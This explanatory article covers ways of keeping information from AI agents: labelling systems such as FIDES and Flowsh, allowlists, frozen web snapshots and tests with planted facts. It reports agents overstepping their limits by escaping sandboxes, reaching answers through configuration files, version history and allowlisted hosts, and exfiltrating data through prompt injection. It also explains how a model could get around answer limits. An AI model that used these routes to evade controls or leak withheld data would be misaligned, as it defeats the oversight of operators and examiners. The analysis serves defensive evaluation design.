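Label checks alone reduced the ordinary agent's performance so much because one untrusted email changed the label of the whole conversation. Hiding the email in a variable recovered some of the loss. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables better, and with the checks off, its performance came within 6.3% of an ordinary agent's.

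Newer systems have further reduced the need for human help. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES to give the planning model the labels and rules so it can plan around them. The extended system can also prompt the user to vouch for a document. For example, if an email lists ten things to do, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o3-mini, the extended system completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

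*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended labels to an agent's command line. The system stores each label with its file, so the label remains when the agent reaches the file by another path or in a later session. A command's output gets the labels of every file the command opens and every site it contacts. The researchers ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol.

| | Unrestricted sandbox | Flowsh |
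|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, with a reviewer approving actions | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed, with no reviewer | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded, with no reviewer | 100% | 0% |

The reviewer was simulated and never made a mistake. Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens than the unrestricted sandbox.

Agents can still lose a value's label when they pass it to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when one CaMeL agent puts a value into the text of its instructions to another, the second treats the whole message as trusted. They fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the record of where the data came from. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the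 fix. The fix reduced the number of tasks completed, but by less with stronger models.

### When the model is the one that must not know

CaMeL and FIDES treat the planning model as trusted and guard against outsiders who try to steer it or steal data through it. The Varnholt examiners want to keep information from the planning model itself, so they would have to change several things about these designs.

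FIDES checks labels before the agent acts or sends something, but the examiners would need the main check earlier, before any text enters the context. The variables could keep text out of the context, but in the AgentDojo tests FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. Its record against injections therefore doesn't show that it can keep a fact from a model.

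The examiners would also have to stop the model from opening variables with the exam label. Letting an agent open variables makes sense when the threat is prompt injection, because an agent that has read a malicious email can do little harm once FIDES restricts its actions. But a model that opens the answer sheet has learned the year, and restricting its actions afterwards doesn't undo that.

The agent could get credit for an answer without opening the variable that holds it. Suppose the exam accepts answers through a submission tool. The agent could have the quarantined model extract the year from the answer sheet into a variable, then submit the variable. The exam would mark the answer correct even though the planning model never saw 1887. The submission tool therefore has to reject exam-labelled data too. An operator withholding weapon instructions would need the same check on everything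 the agent sends to its user.

The guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. FIDES provides explicit secrecy, which covers data that a program copies or computes with but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because, they argue, noninterference would in practice forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after a tool that might have read a secret. The examiners face a similar gap, because hiding only the observatory's 1887 page would point to the answer, just as blocking only that page would.

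### Who labels the web?

An operator defending against prompt injection can label the entire web untrusted, because attackers can write almost anywhere and the agent can still read untrusted pages as long as they don't control its actions. The examiners can't label the entire web "exam", because the agent would lose access to the observatory's yearbook along with the answer sheet. They need different labels for different pages, often on the same site.

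None of these systems supplies such labels. Flowsh gives one label to everything from the same web server, so all of GitHub has the same label, which is as coarse as a domain denylist. AgentDojo didn't come with labels either, so Costa and colleagues labeled a type of field untrusted if any planted attack used it. That works in a benchmark whose attacks are all known, but the examiners don't know where every copy of the answer is.

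They could have a classifier, probably another language model, read each page and assign its label. It should easily recognise an exact copy of the answer sheet, but a paraphrase, a French translation or a biography that dates the comet by the observatory's opening would be harder. The railway page never mentions the comet, so a classifier that judged that page on its own would have no reason to label it. Costa and colleagues assumed that labels already existed or could be inferred, for instance from an email's sender and recipients, and warned that relying on classifiers could weaken the guarantees.

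Anything the classifier misses is labeled public, as is every summary and note based on it, so FIDES would enforce its rules correctly but using the wrong labels.

A plain content filter, such as the one Murphy used to remove pages with later news, would miss the same pages as a labelling system that used the same classifier. If the agent reads each page as it arrives, labels add almost nothing. They are more useful when text passes through several programs before it reaches the agent, because a label stays attached when a program rewords the text, whereas a filter has to recognise the answer again each time. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) makes this point about data leaving an agent. A classifier given only the outgoing text can miss a paraphrase or a coded reference, but a checker that is also told which records the agent has used can compare the text with them.

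With labels, unlike with filters, one false alarm can block harmless information from other pages. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 2% of harmless pages as exam material, and a program summarises 50 harmless pages. A filter would remove one page on average, and the agent would receive a summary of the other 49. With labels, a single wrongly labelled page would make the whole summary off limits. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The program could avoid the problem by leaving flagged pages out of the summary, but it would then be working as a filter.

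Language models make this worse, since any part of what a model reads could affect what it writes. The safe rule is to give its output the join of all its inputs' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. It suggests softer labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a system that tries to identify which inputs actually influenced the output, but it missed some flows. Either method gives the operator an estimate instead of the guarantee that strict labels would provide.

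### A separate reader with short answers

The examiners could avoid labelling individual pages by never letting the planning model read the web. A quarantined model would read the pages and return only short answers of a fixed type, such as yes or no. FIDES ranks answer types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a list to free text. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy could let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page influence an important action, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit.

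The same limit applies to the information the planning model receives. If each answer has *b* bits, it can take at most 2*ᵇ* values, so *k* answers can form at most 2*ᵏᵇ* different sequences. Whatever the questions are, the planning model therefore can't distinguish more than 2*ᵏᵇ* possibilities, and it receives at most *k* × *b* bits. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits, while a page of 1,000 words takes up about 50,000 bits as ordinary text, so the planning model can't reconstruct such a page from ten answers.

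The year of a comet contains much less information. If the model has only the information that the observatory recorded the comet between 1801 and 1900, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the year.

| Question to the reader | Answer | Years still possible |
|---|---|---|
| After 1850? | Yes | 50 |
| After 1875? | Yes | 25 |
| After 1888? | No | 13 |
| After 1882? | Yes | 6 |
| After 1885? | Yes | 3 |
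| After 1886? | Yes | 2 |
| After 1887? | No | 1 |

The agent could find a multiple-choice answer with four options by asking two yes-or-no questions, and a true-or-false answer by asking one. The examiners could allow fewer questions, but six would still narrow the year to two possibilities, and the agent also needs to ask about the other exam questions.

The limit is also easy to set too high. In FIDES, the planning model chooses the type of each answer, so it could list all 100 years as options and get the right one in a single reply. The examiners would have to count the options as well as the replies. If the reader can also refuse to answer, a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes and carries up to 1.6 bits. If 20 agents share notes, a limit of one yes-or-no answer each gives them 20 bits in total.

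A limit of a few bits would give more protection to long instructions for a weapon, because pages of text can't fit within it. But a planning model that already knew most of the procedure from training might only need to choose among eight options for one step, which takes three bits. Costa and colleagues also haven't shown how much useful work an agent can do under such a limit. They left the fixed answer types out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them.

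*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the reader keep some tools, but label rules limit what it can do after reading untrusted data. This reader could follow links and do much of the research itself. The limit on its answers would still apply, but the examiners would be testing the reader's research skills more than the planner's.

### Partial labels and controlled release

With information-flow control, an operator doesn't have to label everything at once. Unlabelled data can have a default label, as files do in Flowsh, and more precise labels can then come from sources the operator trusts. Kim and colleagues suggest that a trusted website could send its own labels with each page, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a digital signature on a document could justify a less restrictive label.

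For the Varnholt exam, the protection depends on how the system treats unlabelled pages. If it treats them as public, it blocks only the copies that somebody has already identified, much as a denylist does. If it treats them as exam material, the agent can't read any web page until somebody releases it. That is a severe restriction, but its mistakes block harmless pages rather than leak the exam. An operator withholding weapon instructions might accept it for that reason.

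Controlled release, also called declassification, lets a person or program remove a restriction in a particular case. Kolluri and colleagues let users vouch for untrusted data but didn't let them declare private data safe in general, because that depends on the situation. They preferred to ask for approval of each action. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels as an open problem.

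A reviewer releasing web pages to the Varnholt agent would have to notice any clue to the comet's year in each one, and would probably release the railway page without hesitation. Reviewers also tire. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. If a reviewer approves the wrong page, the model will have read it by the time anybody notices.

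Information-flow control works best on data that an organisation creates and controls, because the organisation can label the data from the start. Labels might have protected the hacking solution that agents found in a configuration file during CAISI's tests. If the organisers had labelled the solution when they wrote it, and all their software had tracked the labels, the configuration file would have had the label too, even though nobody knew the solution was there. A blog post by a stranger who remembers the same solution would have no label, so a classifier would have to recognise it.

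## What does this mean for sandboxing capable agents?

An operator can't label the public web but can decide how much of it an agent reaches. The operator has five main designs to choose from, each with a different weakness.

| Design | What it guarantees | What can still leak | What work it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web with a denylist | No request goes to a listed address | Unlisted copies, search results, clues on permitted pages | Almost any web research |
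| Live web with a content filter | Nothing, though a good filter removes most leaks | Pages the filter misjudges, and gaps that point to the answer | Most web research, minus pages removed by mistake |
| Allowlist | No request goes to an unlisted address | Anything a permitted host stores, finds or fetches | Tasks whose sources the operator can name in advance |
| Frozen snapshot | The agent reads only stored pages | Answers in those pages, and hints in how the search tool ranks them | Research on whatever the collection covers |
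| No network | Nothing reaches the agent over the network | Files already in the sandbox | Coding, mathematics and work on supplied documents |

These guarantees hold only if the software works and covers every tool the agent has. None of the five designs removes what the model learned in training. An operator can add information-flow control, such as CaMeL or FIDES, to any of them.

### What a permitted host can do

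If a student uploads the Varnholt answer sheet to a new hosting service, a denylist lets an agent reach it until somebody notices. An allowlist blocks the service even if nobody has heard of it, so the examiners only have to check for copies on the hosts they have permitted.

An allowlist is a real improvement, but a permitted host may offer far more than the pages the examiners had in mind. It may carry its users' uploads, as GitHub does, have a search box that shows extracts from other sites, or fetch pages for users, as translation sites and web archives do. In each case the agent contacts only a permitted address but may still receive text from sources the examiners never approved.

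Anthropic ran into this problem with outbound data. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes the sandboxes around three of its products. One of them, Claude Cowork, is a desktop agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine with an allowlist. The list had to include Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude. An outside report showed that a malicious file could lead Claude to send a user's documents through that API to an attacker's account. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list.

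Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a host permits everything the host can do. Its fix was a proxy that checks whose credentials a request carries and blocks requests that would make the server fetch something itself.

The Varnholt examiners could apply the same idea to what comes in. Before permitting the observatory's website, they should check whether it has a forum, a file-sharing page or a search box that reaches other sites. With a filter that reads full URLs, they could permit the yearbooks and refuse the forum. A filter can't always separate what an agent needs from what it shouldn't reach. In CAISI's tests, for example, the package installer that agents needed could also deliver the answer.

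An allowlist also fails if the test came from a permitted source, as happened when Valyu took a test built from PubMed. An agent that can see the list can also get hints from it. If only one permitted site relates to astronomy, the agent knows where to look for the comet.

The larger drawback is that somebody has to name the useful sources in advance. That is feasible for a coding task that needs one package registry. For open-ended research, it defeats much of the purpose, since finding unexpected sources is part of the work.

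### A fixed collection for search agents

With a frozen snapshot, an agent can still search, but the pages don't change. Building one takes a lot of labour, as *BrowseComp-Plus*, the fixed document collection mentioned earlier, shows. Its main purpose is to compare agents fairly, which is difficult when the web and search engines keep changing, but the paper also cites leaked benchmark answers as a reason to leave the live web.

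BrowseComp-Plus is built from the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. OpenAI's o3 was given each question with its answer and asked to find web pages supporting every clue. For 124 questions o3 produced no usable evidence, and for another 137 at least one of the pages couldn't be downloaded. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and looking for missing evidence, and 830 questions were kept.

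A collection containing only pages with evidence would have made the search too easy, so the builders added distractors. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and stored the results. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about 6 evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

| Agent | Search system | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
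| Search-R1 | BM25, a standard keyword method, on the stored pages | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | BM25 on the stored pages | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning, on the stored pages | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | Google on the live web | 59.9% |

These are 2025 models, but the comparison still shows that a fixed collection can support difficult research. The choice of search system changed GPT-5's score by 14 points with the same documents. The live result is harder to compare because it used different pages and a different search system. The collection also leaves out about a third of the original questions, including those whose evidence was hardest to find or download.

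Freezing a document collection doesn't remove leaks already in it. If the collection had included a copy of the benchmark's answers, every agent could find it in every run. But the builders can inspect the entire collection before any agent uses it, which nobody can do with the web. BrowseComp-Plus contains about 520 million words, at about 5,180 per document. That is too much to read by hand, but a language model could check it once, and the result would stay valid until someone changed the files.

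### Stored pages for forecasting

The builders of a forecasting test can collect the web pages before anyone knows the outcome, as the forecasting company FutureSearch does in *Bench to the Future*. The first edition had 299 questions, with tens of thousands of stored pages for each. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) reported results comparable to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open.

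*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition. Its 1,417 questions date from October 2025, and their outcomes were known by the end of December. The researchers stored an average of 10,100 pages per question. Agents search and read those pages with RetroSearch, a tool that imitates ordinary web search.

Working from stored pages doesn't seem to have severely hurt the agents' forecasts. The best single agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better), and GPT-5.4 scored 0.151. The best forecasts made from summaries of live-web research scored 0.129. The models and instructions differed, so this isn't a clean test of the snapshot's effect.

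A third edition of the test has 1,907 questions. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that a server enforces each question's cutoff dates, so no request from the agent can retrieve a later document. One full run costs about $2,000 and gives a score within hours, whereas live questions can take months. FutureSearch can also change one part of its agent and repeat the test with the same pages.

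The snapshot can't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. Blocking more pages wouldn't have helped, because the questions were too old for that model. FutureSearch has to keep making new question sets as training cutoffs move forward.

### Old pages in today's order

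Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, an outside description of the third edition, explains that agents use a frozen snapshot so they can't look up the answers. But a search tool can still reveal something about an outcome without returning a page that states it.

In the second edition, RetroSearch sent the agent's query to Google's live search, removed every page outside the stored collection and kept the rest in Google's order. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that later events can still push old pages up the results, as in date-filtered searches, and that the same query can return different results on different days. RetroSearch's developers acknowledge the possible leak.

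For example, if the collection has one old profile of each candidate in an election, the winner's profile may now rank first. The number of results might also be a hint, since a short list could mean newer pages have pushed most of the old ones out of Google's results.

Nobody has measured how much this helped agents in Bench to the Future, and the effect may be small. Operators can also avoid it. Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark, FABENCH, with a search tool that ranks stored pages using only information in the archive, so the same query always returns the same results. But the operator then has to supply a good search system instead of using Google's, and the BrowseComp-Plus scores show how much that choice can matter.

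### What the agent loses in a snapshot

FABENCH also directly compares an archive of stored pages with the screened live web, using 287 yes-or-no questions asked as of 1 July 2026. The archive has about 20.1 million English news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood just before that date. For live pages, a language model reviews the text and withholds anything that contains information from after 1 July or whose timing is unclear.

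Eight models answered the questions under four conditions. The scores below are averages on the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100.

| What the agent could search | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.0 |
| The archive | 55.7 |
| The screened live web | 56.5 |
| Both | 56.4 |

The archive alone gave agents about four-fifths of the improvement they got from using both sources. The difference between using both sources and using either one alone was not statistically clear for any model.

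Some losses were larger than the average. In technology, health and culture, agents gained roughly 2 to 3.5 points from the archive and 4 to 6 points from both sources. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important evidence was often on company and regulator websites, which a news archive may not include. An operator who freezes only news would therefore handicap an agent more on questions about drug approvals than on questions about interest rates.

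Some of the live web's advantage could also come from leaks. The reviewer withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it judged. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of the reviews with more reasoning, they found 14 pages that had passed the first time but seemed to contain later information. That is a low rate, but the repeat reviews may have missed some leaks too, because they used the same kind of reviewer.

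The reviewer is never shown the question or its answer, which is an advantage over some other content filters. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that filters both search results and full pages. According to Wang and colleagues, its filter has access to the outcome, and it once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had turned out to be right. Such filtering can bias the remaining evidence towards a wrong answer, or let the agent infer the right answer from what is missing.

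Missing pages are harder to notice than leaked ones. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them none of its forecasts favored the correct outcome. They couldn't tell whether the agent had reasoned badly, the event had been a surprise, or the collection lacked the page it needed.

A snapshot also can't show how an agent handles today's news or a website that changes as people use it. FutureSearch still enters live forecasting tournaments, partly because a team that keeps adjusting its agent to one fixed test may make it good only at that test.

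### Closed sandboxes that were open

A snapshot of stored articles limits what an agent can learn only if the agent cannot also reach the live web. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news for forecasting agents, therefore disables web search and commands such as curl, and limits which files an agent can read. Its researchers chose stored articles after finding problems with a search engine's date filter.

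Operators can be wrong about whether the network is closed. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave some test environments live internet access, although Claude had been told it had none. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environments had known about the access. The first review missed some runs. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and concluded that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

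The examiners also have to turn off any search tools that run outside the sandbox. They should check what is on the disk too, since Anthropic reports that Claude models have found answers to a coding test in a project's version history.

Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to follow stricter practices when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends no internet access by default for cybersecurity tests, with a connection only to the model's own API. It also recommends that evaluators verify the configuration before every test, monitor the runs live, and tell the model not to use the internet rather than that there is no internet, because the second statement may be false. In October 2026, Anthropic cut internet access for its AI evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according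 to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

Correct settings may not be enough either. The cryptographer Matthew Green opens *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) with an example from OpenAI. In the spring of 2026, the company's agents reached the open internet even though their sandbox allowed only one outside connection, to a software package service. The software behind that connection had flaws its makers didn't know about. An internal team noticed unusual activity in late May, but OpenAI didn't act until early July.

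Unknown flaws are a more serious objection to sandboxes than wrong settings, because an operator can check every setting and still miss an unknown flaw. They are also a reason to permit few connections, since each one adds software that could fail. Anthropic's containment post draws a similar conclusion from experience. The widely used isolation software in Anthropic's products held up, but the allowlist proxy that the company wrote itself failed.

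Anthropic still prioritizes limits on the environment over training and monitoring, which only change what a model is likely to do. Its automatic reviewer for Claude Code misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. But isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy is to export logs afterwards, which doesn't allow live monitoring.

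### Choosing a design for the purpose

For a benchmark, the best choice depends on what the questions test. A mathematics exam usually needs no network. A test of research skills can use a snapshot of the web if its builders have checked the stored pages for answers and the search tool ranks those pages locally. If the test has to use the live web, the examiners can combine a denylist with a content filter and audit the transcripts. A few leaks may be tolerable, because the examiners can estimate their effect and correct the score.

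A denylist is a poor way to enforce a date cutoff. Using pages stored before the cutoff works much better, as long as the model's training also ended before then. If the archive has too few pages, the operator can add screened live pages and report those results separately, as Wang and colleagues did, so that readers can judge how much the conclusion depends on the screening.

Withholding hazardous knowledge requires the strictest design, because one leak may be enough to cause harm. The safest starting point is a sandbox with no network access. If the work needs documents, specialists can review a small collection and put it in the sandbox, though they may overlook facts that become dangerous in combination. The operator also needs a model that didn't learn the material in training. These measures don't suit a general assistant that anyone can ask to search the web. Its operator has to rely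 mainly on restricting what the model will help with, and a denylist can only remove some known sources.

A denylist is reasonable for everyday browsing, which needs the live web, because a person who asks an agent to compare train tickets isn't trying to keep a fact from it. The list can block known malicious sites with little downside, while limits on files, passwords and outgoing messages reduce the harm from sites it misses. Anthropic also adjusts how isolated an agent is based on how well the user can supervise it. Claude Code asks programmers to approve some actions, while Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine because office workers may not be able to judge a technical command.

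### Planting facts to find leaks

Before relying on a sandbox, the examiners should test the weakness particular to its design:

- **Denylist:** request the listed addresses from every tool, then search for phrases from the answer sheet to find copies.
- **Content filter:** supply harmless pages along with known leaks, including paraphrases, translations and search results, and count both kinds of error.
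- **Allowlist:** check what users can upload to each permitted host, and whether the host searches or fetches other sites.
- **Frozen snapshot:** search all the stored pages for the answers, and repeat some queries weeks apart to see whether the order changes.
- **No network:** try to contact a server the examiners control from every program in the sandbox, and check that server's log.

They should also test the model on the exam questions without tools to find out what it already knows, and confirm that each question is still answerable inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended one is impossible.

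A planted fact can test the whole system at once. Testers invent a fact that no model could have learned in training, put it where the agent shouldn't be able to read it, and ask the agent about it. Anthropic's staff did something similar after discussing a malicious prompt in the company's Slack, which some internal agents read. They added a distinctive string to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

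The examiners at Varnholt could invent a telescope and publish a different four-digit serial number for it in each place they want to test.

| Where they plant the number | Number | What it means if the agent reports it |
|---|---|---|
| exam-answers.example, which they have blocked | 4418 | The block failed, or a search result carried the text |
| A mirror on a small hosting service | 7062 | The agent can read unlisted copies |
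| A page the agent is allowed to read | 9935 | The test works |

The examiners need the permitted page to interpret any failure to report the other two numbers. If the agent doesn't report 9935 either, the search engine may not have indexed the new pages, or the agent may not have looked very hard. The examiners should index all three pages in the same way and give the agent a reason to look for the number. They should also search the logs for 4418 and 7062, since an agent may read a number without mentioning it.

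An agent that guesses at random has a one in 10,000 chance of naming a particular number, so a correct answer is strong evidence of a leak. A clean result is weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure. If a sandbox leaks in a fraction *r* of runs, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. After 100 clean runs, a leak rate of up to about 3% is still plausible at the usual 95% level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Somebody withholding weapon instructions should require more than the 100 runs that might satisfy the examiners.

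To test for inference, testers could put half of a planted serial number on each of two permitted pages and see whether the agent combines them. Planted facts can't help testers find a copy of blocked information that a stranger has uploaded somewhere they didn't think to test. Testers also need new numbers for later tests, because the old ones may have spread through published logs or entered a model's training data.
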